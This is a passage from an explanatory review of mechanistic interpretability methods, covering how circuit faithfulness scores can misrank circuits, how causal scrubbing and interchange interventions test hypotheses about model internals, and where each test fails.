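Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, offer a more reassuring explanation of the extreme values. On one sentence from a subject-verb agreement task, $|1 - f|$ was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 for a larger one. They found that extreme scores usually occur when the denominator of $f$ is close to zero, because the model barely distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these sentences. Small denominators probably explain the outliers, but it is less clear that they explain the spread among ordinary sentences.

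A yes-or-no measure avoids division. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) checks whether the circuit picks the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. A circuit that reproduces only the model's right answers doesn't explain its mistakes.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

An unreliable score does the most harm when researchers use it to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often the choice goes wrong. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more of the model. Each circuit $S$ got a faithfulness score $F$ on 100 prompts:

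$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the circuit's probabilities for all possible outputs, $p_S$, differ from the model's, $p_M$. The best possible $F$ is 0. Each circuit also got a score $Q$, the share of 100 other prompts on which its answer matched the full model's. A "misranking" is a pair of circuits in which the one with the lower $Q$ has the higher $F$.

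Geng and colleagues first edited published circuits by hand, swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of the components for others. They used four tasks in ordinarily trained language models and ten in InterpBench, a set of small models with known mechanisms. On the four language-model tasks, $F$ misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits when the replacement values came from resampling. On Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year, the rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, about the same as random guessing. In those misranked pairs, the circuit that $F$ favored had a $Q$ about 26 points lower on average.

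Zero ablation was not always the worst choice. It misranked only 3.9% of pairs when one member of the pair was the published circuit for indirect object identification, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

They then ran four automated search methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes. EAP estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. EAP-IG averages those gradients over several steps between a corrupted input and a normal one, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. These are the misranking rates for pairs of circuits found by the same method on the four language-model tasks:

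| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Using another measure did not help much. Across all four methods, the rate under resampling was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking of circuits to "context distortion". A circuit's components still take input from outside the circuit, and ablation changes that input, so a circuit may score well because it tolerates the change. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in $Q$ by at least half a point. They then restored the full model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one such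 restoration gave the better circuit the higher score on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the problem. But the search tried up to 50 random restorations per pair and needed only one to work, so the figure of 96 doesn't mean a typical restoration fixes the ranking. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that restored signals may supply information the circuit could not compute on its own.

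The larger difficulty is that $Q$ is also an ablation score. It measures how often the circuit agrees with the model when resampled activations replace everything outside the circuit. The 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling often disagree about which circuit is better, but it doesn't show that resampling is right. Geng and colleagues state that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism.

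The misranking rates under resampling don't have this problem, since $F$ and $Q$ then use the same kind of ablation, but the differences in $Q$ are small. In the misranked pairs from the search methods, the circuit that ranked higher on $F$ scored on average between 0.9 and 2.0 points lower on $Q$. Each circuit ran on 100 held-out prompts with three sets of replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one point is three answers out of 300. Some of these misrankings are probably noise, but not all misrankings under resampling are. Among the edited circuits for the language-model tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings had a gap of at least five points in $Q$.

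### The same method on different prompts

Even with all six choices fixed, a search may return a different circuit for a different sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, made 100 new datasets from each original by sampling its prompts with replacement (bootstrapping), and repeated the search on each. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections.

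Faithfulness scores differ partly because a connection matters more on some prompts than on others. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half its average effect. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Settings that papers seldom discuss had even larger effects. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using two combinations of replacement value and averaging method. One combination produced a circuit with 28 connections and the other a circuit with 10, and only three connections were in both. The larger circuit disagreed with the full model on 19% of prompts and the smaller one on 20%, so their faithfulness barely differed.

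Better estimates remove some of this variation. EAP-IG gives every step between the two inputs the same weight, including steps where the activation hardly changes. Wu and colleagues weight each step by how much the activation changes, and their circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's from one sample to the next. They could not remove the variation between differently worded prompts, because the model seems to use different circuits for different templates.

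Unstable circuits can still be correct. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task and found that circuits with different connections were functionally interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared was enough to achieve at least 99% of their performance. So even when the evidence supports the core of a circuit, it may not support an exact list of connections.

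Unlike Wang and colleagues' criteria, Shi and colleagues' hypothesis tests do not require a search through subsets of the circuit. But they test a circuit that has already been chosen, so a pass does not show that another sample of prompts would have led to the same circuit. The result also applies only to the kind of ablation used in the test.

### Combining scores across circuit sizes

Most search methods rank connections by importance, so each can produce circuits of different sizes. MIB, a 2025 benchmark for comparing these methods, computes the normalized score at a series of sizes and summarizes the resulting curve in two ways. The area under the curve rewards high scores, including scores above 1. The area between the curve and 1 penalizes scores above 1 as much as scores below it. According to Makou and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG performs best on average on MIB, and other gradient-based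 methods are competitive.

The area under a faithfulness curve can hide differences at the high-faithfulness end, which matters most for completeness. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares indirect object circuits in an ordinary model and in one trained to resist misleading inputs. The ordinary model has the larger area, 0.87 against 0.60, and is easier to explain roughly. But the two models need circuits of the same size to reach 85% faithfulness, and beyond that point the ordinary model's curve flattens while the other keeps climbing steeply, so the ordinary model is harder to explain almost completely.

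### What a faithfulness figure has to report

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to test a circuit as they state it, for example by testing a claim about connections on connections. Méloux and colleagues want papers to report how much the circuit and its error vary over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest a minimum mean Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which most of their own results don't reach.

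*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that reports several checks instead of a single score. This helps only if the checks can fail independently. Geng and colleagues made 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits on the language-model tasks, and in 1,354 of them, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all favored the worse circuit. All three metrics came from the same ablated runs, so a set of checks should also vary the ablation.

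A full report of Wang and colleagues' 87% faithfulness score would give the six choices, the sentences used to compute the averages, and whether the division came before or after averaging. A reader would still need to know how much the score varies across sentences, what it is under resampling, and some measure of how much the list of heads depends on the prompts used to find it.

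## Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues' 87% scores a list of heads, not the roles assigned to them. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a test that also covers the roles. Their draft became the method that Redwood Research published in 2022. Miller and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing resamples activations both inside and outside the circuit.

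Suppose an attention head only detects whether a number is even. The model should then perform just as well if a researcher replaces the head's activation on 4 with its activation on 10. An interpretation therefore implies which activations can be swapped without hurting performance. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as possible at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

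### Stating a hypothesis

A hypothesis $h = (G, I, c)$ has three parts:

- $G$ is a graph of the model, usually extended to include the correct label and the loss (a number that is higher the worse the prediction). The researcher may redraw the graph, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as it still gives the same output on every input in the dataset.
- $I$ is the interpretation graph. Its nodes compute readable things, such as whether the first number is greater than 3.
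- $c$ is the correspondence, which matches each node of $I$ to a different node of $G$. Wherever $I$ has an arrow between two nodes, $G$ must have an arrow between their partners.

Nodes of $G$ with no partner in $I$ count as unimportant. The correspondence doesn't specify which activation represents "True" or "False", so the researcher needn't know how the model encodes its information. The test only checks whether, when a node of $I$ has the same value on two inputs, its partner's activations on those inputs are interchangeable.

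### A worked example

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a model that reads three numbers and predicts whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Consider two inputs, each with its correct label:

$$x_1 = (5, 6, 7, \text{True}) \qquad x_2 = (8, 0, 4, \text{True})$$

Three components, A, B and C, read the numbers and feed a fourth, D, which gives the prediction. The hypothesis assigns these roles:

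| Component | Claimed role | Value on $x_1$ | Value on $x_2$ | Can its activations on $x_1$ and $x_2$ be swapped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is the first number greater than 3? | True | True | Yes |
| B | Is the second number greater than 3? | True | False | No |
| C | Unimportant | – | – | Yes |
| D | Is A or B true? | True | True | Yes |

The hypothesis also permits swaps among the inputs to A and B. Only the first number should matter to A, so the second and third numbers that A reads can come from anywhere. The same goes for the first and third numbers that B reads.

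The algorithm combines these swaps by working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a random reference input and keep its label for scoring.
2. For each important node that feeds the current one, draw a random input on which the matching node of $I$ has the same value as on the current reference. Use that input as the reference for everything further back along this route.
3. For all the unimportant nodes that feed the current one, draw a single random input from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
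4. On reaching the model's input, compute forward again with the activations collected.
5. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the results.

Suppose a run starts from $x_1$. D's role is True on both inputs, so the algorithm may draw $x_2$ for D, which makes $x_2 = (8, 0, 4)$ the reference. A's role is also True on both inputs, so the algorithm may draw $x_1$ for A. B's role is False on $x_2$ but True on $x_1$, so B keeps $x_2$. C can take any input, such as $x_1$.

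One level further back, A must keep its first number, 5, but takes the other two from a random input, say $x_2$. B must keep its second number, 0, and takes the other two from $x_1$. D therefore combines three signals:

$$D\big(A(5, 0, 4),\; B(5, 0, 7),\; C(5, 6, 7)\big)$$

If the hypothesis is right, A signals True, B signals False, and D predicts True, which matches the label. B's activation has changed even though the table rules out swapping it directly. This is valid because the algorithm first moved all of D to $x_2$.

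Now suppose that A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 6. The unaltered model still answers both inputs correctly, because B signals True on $x_1$ and A signals True on $x_2$. In the scrubbed run, A receives a 5 and signals False, B also signals False, and D gives the wrong answer. The scrubbed run therefore reveals an error in A's stated role that could not be detected from the unaltered model's answers on these two inputs.

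Over many runs the algorithm produces the scrubbed expectation, which the researcher compares with the model's ordinary average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{scrubbed}}(h, D) \quad \text{against} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset (not the component in the example) and $f$ is the measured behavior, usually the loss. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, thinks its main contribution is giving a single number for a whole explanation, and he sees no way to get one without making all the swaps together.

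### Percentage of loss recovered

Redwood Research usually reports the result on a scale from the model's own loss to the loss with randomized labels:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The researcher computes $L_{\text{random}}$ by shuffling the labels so that they no longer correspond to the model's outputs. A hypothesis that makes no connection between inputs and outputs scores 0%, and one that preserves the model's average loss scores 100%. Scores can fall outside this range.

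The choice of zero point matters because shuffling leaves the model as confident as before. A confident model with random labels does much worse than someone who knows nothing and guesses cautiously, so the scale starts from very poor performance.

### The parenthesis checker

Redwood's researchers first tested a three-layer transformer, with two heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model was 99.99% accurate on randomly generated strings. Based on earlier work, they believed that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds. The third checks that, reading from the right, the nesting depth is never negative.

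They then specified that the two counting heads rely on the first symbol and on an earlier head, which computes the proportion of open parentheses. They also specified that the depth head combines separate checks made at every position.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles of the three heads | 0.30 | 91% | 93% |
| Roles, and the source of the count | 0.53 | 87% | 88% |
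| Roles, and the depth check at each position | 0.68 | 88% | 84% |
| Roles, count and depth check together | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |

The full model's loss was 0.0003, and the loss with shuffled labels was 4.30. Redwood Research concludes that the hypotheses are reasonably but not completely accurate, because they either leave out some routes or describe some features imperfectly.

### Induction heads

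The second model tested was a two-layer language model with attention heads but no MLP layers. An induction head completes repeated patterns by predicting "B" after "A B … A". Like any attention head, it compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions that match. In the simple explanation, the query and value depend only on the token at their own position, and the key comes from a head that records the previous token.

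Scrubbing the value, key and query separately recovered 90%, 79% and 51% of the loss. Scrubbing all three together recovered only 35%. Redwood's researchers had asked some of the people who first described induction heads to guess this result, and the guesses were roughly right.

The researchers then allowed more information through:

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
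| Simple story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add first-layer heads' typical attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| For queries, treat three heads that attend to repeats of the current token as attending to that token itself | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Another version reached 91% by leaving several first-layer heads unscrubbed, but the researchers preferred the 86% version because it made more specific claims about what those heads do. The last hypothesis in the table preserves much more of the behavior than the simple story does, but it is a worse explanation in one respect, because it is too complicated to state in a sentence.

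These percentages have a different zero point from those for the parenthesis checker. Here 0% is the loss when the induction heads run on an unrelated text (0.213), and 100% is the ordinary loss (0.160). Comparing the 86% for induction with the 84% for parentheses therefore can't show which model the researchers understood better.

### The indirect object circuit

A member of Wang and colleagues' team later applied causal scrubbing to their circuit. When the MLP layers could carry information along every route in the circuit, the scrubbed model had a logit difference of 1.85, or 50% of the original. In a stricter version, the heads within the circuit could pass information to one another only directly, and the logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22%. Both results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points respectively.

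The researcher who ran the test suggested two reasons for the gap between these scores and the original 87%. Resampling seems to do more damage than mean ablation in this circuit. Causal scrubbing also preserves only the routes named in the hypothesis, while the original test preserved whole heads and every route between them. The second reason is less certain, because Miller and colleagues found that restricting the circuit to its claimed connections raised its score under mean ablation. The researcher concluded that the explanation was worse than it had appeared from the 87% score, but that the new scores were not low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims.

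Even these tests checked only which routes carry information, not the three-step algorithm, because they used the original sentence for routes inside the circuit and a sentence with other names for routes outside it. The induction tests also checked only routes. Of these tests, only those on the parenthesis checker could have shown that the stated roles were wrong.

### Why specific hypotheses score lower

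A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, often several layers deep, so small errors accumulate. The most detailed parenthesis hypothesis could combine 51 different strings in one run, with 42 of them feeding the depth head. That head rejects a string if it detects a problem anywhere, so one stray signal can change the result. If each of 40 independently drawn positions had a 2% chance of containing a stray signal, there would be a 55% chance that at least one did.

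The effect showed up mainly on balanced strings. Under an early version of the depth hypothesis, the scrubbed model's loss on them averaged 3.61 because it kept classifying them as unbalanced. Errors from different parts of an explanation also added up. Scrubbing with the hypotheses about the count and the depth check separately gave losses of 0.53 and 0.68, and scrubbing with both together gave a loss of 1.22.

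A more detailed hypothesis should therefore be expected to score lower. A vague hypothesis that scores 93% may be a poorer explanation than a detailed one that scores 72%, but the metric doesn't measure detail, so a researcher can't use it to weigh detail against score.

### What the number means

Redwood's researchers later acknowledged an awkward comparison that they had left out of the original results. About 26% of the strings in the parenthesis dataset were balanced. A program that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

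$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) = 0.573$$

This is less than half the loss of the 72% hypothesis. Although the program explains nothing, it would recover about 87% of the loss, more than the 84% hypothesis.

The researchers replied that comparison with a constant guess is unfair to the scrubbed model, which has the original's extreme confidence and so incurs a large loss for each mistake. They expected it to beat the constant guess easily if someone rescaled its confidence. The accuracy figures support them to some extent, because the scrubbed model was right on 82% of strings and always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%. A skeptic answered that others shouldn't be expected to care about scores worse than a constant guess's without much more justification. The skeptic is right at least about the reporting, because a percentage of loss recovered is hard to interpret without the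 loss of a constant guess beside it.

Shlegeris came to share some of this doubt. A few months after publication, he wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He thought explanations with these scores might be good enough for safety work or too incomplete to be useful, and he proposed judging them by whether they help with some practical task.

He nevertheless defended the metric in a later review, calling it "the most reasonable metric by a pretty large margin". He thought the scores looked bad because the explanations were bad. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and he credited causal scrubbing for his team's decision to stop trying to produce one.

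Another researcher worried that the method is too strict for a genuine circuit to pass. Shlegeris replied in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, which tests the method on small graphs with known mechanisms. In his view, the hypothesis makes an especially aggressive prediction, that all these swaps will leave the average unchanged. A clear failure is then hard to reconcile with the hypothesis as stated, though he was unsure how bad a middling score is. This is a persuasive defense of using the test to reject explanations, but it gives much less reason to trust a pass, since a false hypothesis can also make a true prediction.

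### False hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing works as it should on simple cases. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* built a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order and tested hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. The correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for random labels. Swapping the two digits that the graph adds first did not change the loss, as expected, and hypotheses that got more of the computation wrong had higher losses.

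However, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the dataset, because they permit the same swaps. On Wang and colleagues' dataset, the false last-name interpretation would therefore get the same score as the three-step algorithm.

Strong correlation can hide an error almost as well. Redwood's first hypothesis about the parenthesis checker left out the counting heads' check of the first symbol but still recovered 88%. Adding the check raised the score to 93%, but the 88% score had given no sign that a check was missing.

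Leaving out inhibitory components can raise an explanation's score even though it makes the explanation less complete. The negative name movers, for example, lower the correct name's logit. If a hypothesis treats them as unimportant, causal scrubbing replaces their output with output unrelated to the current names, and the scrubbed model may then favor the correct name more strongly. That gain can offset the loss from another omission, so an explanation with two omissions can look more complete than an explanation with one.

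Resampling can also remove noise that harms the real model. Suppose two terms $a$ and $b$ both carry the same random error, with variance 1. In the model their errors add up to a variance of

$$\text{Var}(a + b) = 1 + 1 + 2\,\text{Cov}(a, b) = 4$$

If the algorithm draws $a$ and $b$ from different inputs, the covariance becomes 0 and the variance falls to 2. The scrubbed model then makes smaller errors than the hypothesis justifies. Redwood's researchers saw a similar effect with the parenthesis checker when they split the input to the depth head into several terms, claimed that some were unimportant, and drew each term from a separate string. The hypothesis had become more specific, but mixing the terms weakened stray signals of imbalance and raised its score from 77% to 84%, which the researchers considered an illegitimate improvement.

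Gains and losses on different inputs can cancel out in the average. In another test from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the model adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2. Its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last entry, so the algorithm may replace that entry at random. Half the time the replacement is the same number and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time it lowers the sum and the error falls to 0, and a quarter of the time it raises the sum and the error grows to 4:

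$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0) + \tfrac{1}{4}(4) = 2$$

The hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, but looking at individual inputs, as the study recommends, would immediately expose its flaws. Redwood's researchers used averages because a model's outputs contain noise that has no interesting cause, and a test that compared every output would require explaining that noise too.

A hypothesis can even give the scrubbed model information that the real model lacks. Redwood's researchers imagine a model that must guess a bit it cannot compute. It guesses on easy questions and answers "I don't know" on hard ones, where mistakes are heavily penalized. The false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess on easy questions and the correct answer on hard ones. Under this hypothesis, the algorithm may replace a hard question whose answer is 1 with an easy question on which the model guesses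 1. About half of the "I don't know" answers on hard questions become correct ones, because the substitutes are chosen using the correct answer.

Causal scrubbing can give a perfect score to explanations that reveal little or nothing about how a network works. A researcher may redraw $G$ as any graph with the same outputs on the dataset, and so may replace the network with a lookup table and explain the table. If $f$ is the loss and the model is always right, $G$ can be the constant zero. A hypothesis in which every node matters and passes on all the information it receives also gets a perfect score, because it permits no swap that would change anything, much as the whole network does when a researcher offers it as its own circuit. Redwood's researchers accept this because they designed the method to test a given interpretation, not to guarantee that it is illuminating.

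A milder version of the problem affects any node that stands for a large part of the network. If the claim is that this part sorts a list, causal scrubbing can't reveal which sorting algorithm it uses. To find out, the researcher has to break the node into steps, which may behave differently on inputs outside the dataset.

Causal scrubbing can also fail to test claims about very narrow features. For example, if a hypothesis depends on a particular first name at three exact positions in a text, and the dataset contains only one such text, the algorithm can only swap that text for itself, so the claim goes untested. The method also forbids swaps between inputs that are merely similar. If a component encodes a continuous quantity such as length, 3.01 and 3.02 count as different values. Redwood's researchers experimented with a generalized version that allows approximate matches, but did not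 settle how it should combine hypotheses.

### Adding an adversary

Redwood Research proposes to catch many of these errors by letting an opponent add any detail to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the addition permit it. If an added detail changes the scrubbed loss considerably, the original omits something important. For example, an opponent could add the negative name movers to a hypothesis that omits them, and the inflated score would fall. An opponent could also require the algorithm to draw the depth head's terms from the same string, which would bring the 84% back down to 77%.

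Shlegeris described a related test, in which the researcher picks the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. He believed the two tests were equivalent, but a commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* disagreed for the version that picks the single worst swap, and the example with the extra 2 supports the commenter. Adding details never exposes the false hypothesis in that example, because within any group of interchangeable lists, a 1 replaces a −1 as often as the reverse, so the average error stays at 2. Choosing the worst swap means always inserting a 1, which raises the average error to 3. However, the worst case may reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

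Redwood's researchers published the proposal before it was complete. An opponent may want to redraw $G$ in a way that doesn't fit the original, and the researchers had no general method for merging the two versions. They also had no settled way to reward specific explanations. An opponent can always add more detail, so the process might end with an explanation that no person could understand.

### The cost of following every path

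The algorithm draws separate inputs for each path through the interpretation graph, so it visits each node once for every path from that node to the output. In the worst case, the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, information can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP layer or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, paths, before counting token positions. Most hypotheses name only a few of these paths, and unimportant nodes take little compute to handle. But testing an explanation takes more compute the closer it comes to covering the whole network, which is a serious drawback for a standard of completeness.

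*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the search method ACDC, avoids most of this work by restricting the hypotheses. ACDC tests only whether a path matters, and the researcher assigns no role to any node. This makes each test quick, although the search still has to consider many connections. According to Miller and colleagues, a 2023 method from some of the same Redwood researchers also dropped the requirement to explain every node. Both methods save work by giving up the part of causal scrubbing that tests an interpretation.

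### Later use

Shlegeris thought few researchers had built on causal scrubbing because it is tedious to implement, makes explanations look bad, and addresses a question researchers had not cared enough about. Another researcher replied that it had worked reasonably well on many very small models. In one such test, the known account of how a network does modular addition held up well.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) used causal scrubbing on a small transformer. It treats recovering most of the loss as showing that an activation corresponds to a specific variable in the proposed algorithm. That conclusion is too strong, because many false hypotheses can recover all of the loss, but the result is still better evidence about a component's role than an ablation that only shows the component matters.

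In 2026, Barez and colleagues listed causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit, along with interchange interventions. But researchers who take it as their standard do not always meet it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models trained with most of their weights at zero, which should make their circuits easier to isolate. Values that the researchers had labeled as equivalent were interchangeable on some tasks, but not reliably. In early results, even the requirement to resample the parts outside the circuit was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The researchers therefore validated their circuits with mean ablation and argued that this lost little.

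## Testing a stated algorithm with interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing swaps activations that an interpretation treats as equivalent and checks that performance is preserved. A researcher can also swap activations that the interpretation treats as different. The output should then change in the way the stated algorithm predicts. This test, called an interchange intervention, is central to the theory of causal abstraction that Geiger and colleagues developed.

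The theory describes both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables, each computed from others. An alignment matches every variable in the algorithm with a separate part of the network. The algorithm is a correct account of the network, or a "causal abstraction" of it, if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always lead to the same output.

### Adding three numbers

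Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S, and then adds the third. The researcher suspects that a hidden neuron, L3, holds S.

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, [1, 3, 5]. S is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on a source input, [4, 5, 6]. S is 9 and the output is 15.
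3. Run it on the base input again, but set S to 9. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on the base input, but copy in L3's activation from the source input.

If the network outputs 14, this is evidence that L3 holds S. Other contents would usually lead to other outputs:

| What L3 holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 11 = 12 |
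| The first number alone | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The total | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

Two of the rival hypotheses predict 12, so this pair of inputs can't tell them apart. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{b,s}\big[\,N_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

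Here $b$ is the base input and $s$ is the source input. $A$ is the algorithm with its variable $V$ set to the value it takes on $s$, and $N$ is the network with the matching part $Z$ set to its activation on $s$. If every source is the same as its base, IIA equals ordinary accuracy. A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still have low IIA, because it may reach the right answers by different steps from the algorithm's.

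Researchers can test every case on a small enough task, but only a sample of cases for language models. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and decides whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, and the network agreed with the intended algorithm on all 531,441 combinations of one base input and two source inputs.

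The choice of inputs matters as much here as it does for scrubbing. On Wang and colleagues' dataset, the three-step algorithm and the false last-name interpretation predict the same output after every swap. Telling them apart requires a sentence from outside the dataset, such as one in which both names occur twice.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, which is too strict for most trained networks. Geiger and colleagues define a graded version that depends on three choices: how to measure the difference between the network's result and the algorithm's, how often to test each intervention, and how to summarize the differences.

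One example from Geiger and colleagues amounts to comparing the last digit of a sum with the sum of the two numbers' last digits. These agree for 55 of the 100 possible pairs of digits and differ by 10 for the other 45. The average error is therefore 4.5, the worst error is 10, and the share of exact matches is 55%. IIA is a share of exact matches. It suits a claim about which answer a model gives, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers that answer. Geiger and colleagues say the choice of summary depends on its purpose, and note that safety may require a perfect match on some kinds of input.

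### Finding the matching part by rotation

In the example, a single neuron held S. In trained networks a variable is usually spread over many neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for directions in the space of activations instead. It rotates the coordinate system, swaps some of the new coordinates between two runs, and rotates back. For one direction $v$ of length 1, the base activation $h_b$ becomes

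$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

where $h_s$ is the source activation. Only the component along $v$ changes. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's predictions. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that the search did not use. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied to the language model Alpaca, also learns how many coordinates to swap.

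Even a perfect score can support a description that is too simple. The 2023 experiments that introduced DAS found perfect alignments for two variables, which represented whether two objects are equal and whether one word entails another. On closer study, the entailment representation split into parts that encoded which words were present, but the equality representation did not split this way.

### Errors that each test catches

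Causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs count as equivalent. Geiger and colleagues point out that it never intervenes on the algorithm. Suppose a researcher describes L3 correctly but also claims that an idle neuron, L2, carries S to the output. Scrubbing swaps L2's activations between inputs with the same S, which leaves the output unchanged, so the test doesn't detect the false claim. An interchange intervention on L2 does detect it, because the output stays at 9, whereas it would change if the claim were true.

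IIA also scores each pair separately, so an error that raises one output can't offset an error that lowers another. Errors did offset each other in this way in some of the false hypotheses that passed causal scrubbing.

Scrubbing is better than interchange interventions at finding omissions. An interchange intervention on L3 leaves the rest of the network running normally on the base input, so S can get a perfect score even if we don't know where the network stores the third number. Even if we align every variable in the algorithm, the interventions leave the unmatched parts of the network unchanged. Scrubbing resamples those parts too, so performance falls if the model needed them. High IIA is therefore good evidence about a variable's role but weak evidence that an explanation is complete.

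### Dormant pathways

A learned direction may pass the test by creating a variable that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with two perpendicular directions. Activations along the "disconnected" direction differ between the two inputs, but nothing downstream depends on them. Activations along the "dormant" direction are the same on both inputs, but changing them would change the output. DAS can combine the two:

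$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

Suppose the coordinates along these directions are (1, 0) on the source and (−1, 0) on the base. Applying the swap formula gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The dormant coordinate is now 1, although it is 0 on both inputs, and the output changes as it would if the network normally used the feature.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. It seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it lay in an MLP layer that, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues found others in factual recall, and expect them in most MLP layers between two communicating components. To detect the illusion, they remove the disconnected part of a direction and swap activations along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, they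 consider the direction illusory.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that this check can reject a correct explanation. Their counterexample is Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies a number $x$ through three hidden units with activations $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit clearly carries the number. Its direction splits into a disconnected part and a remainder:

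$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

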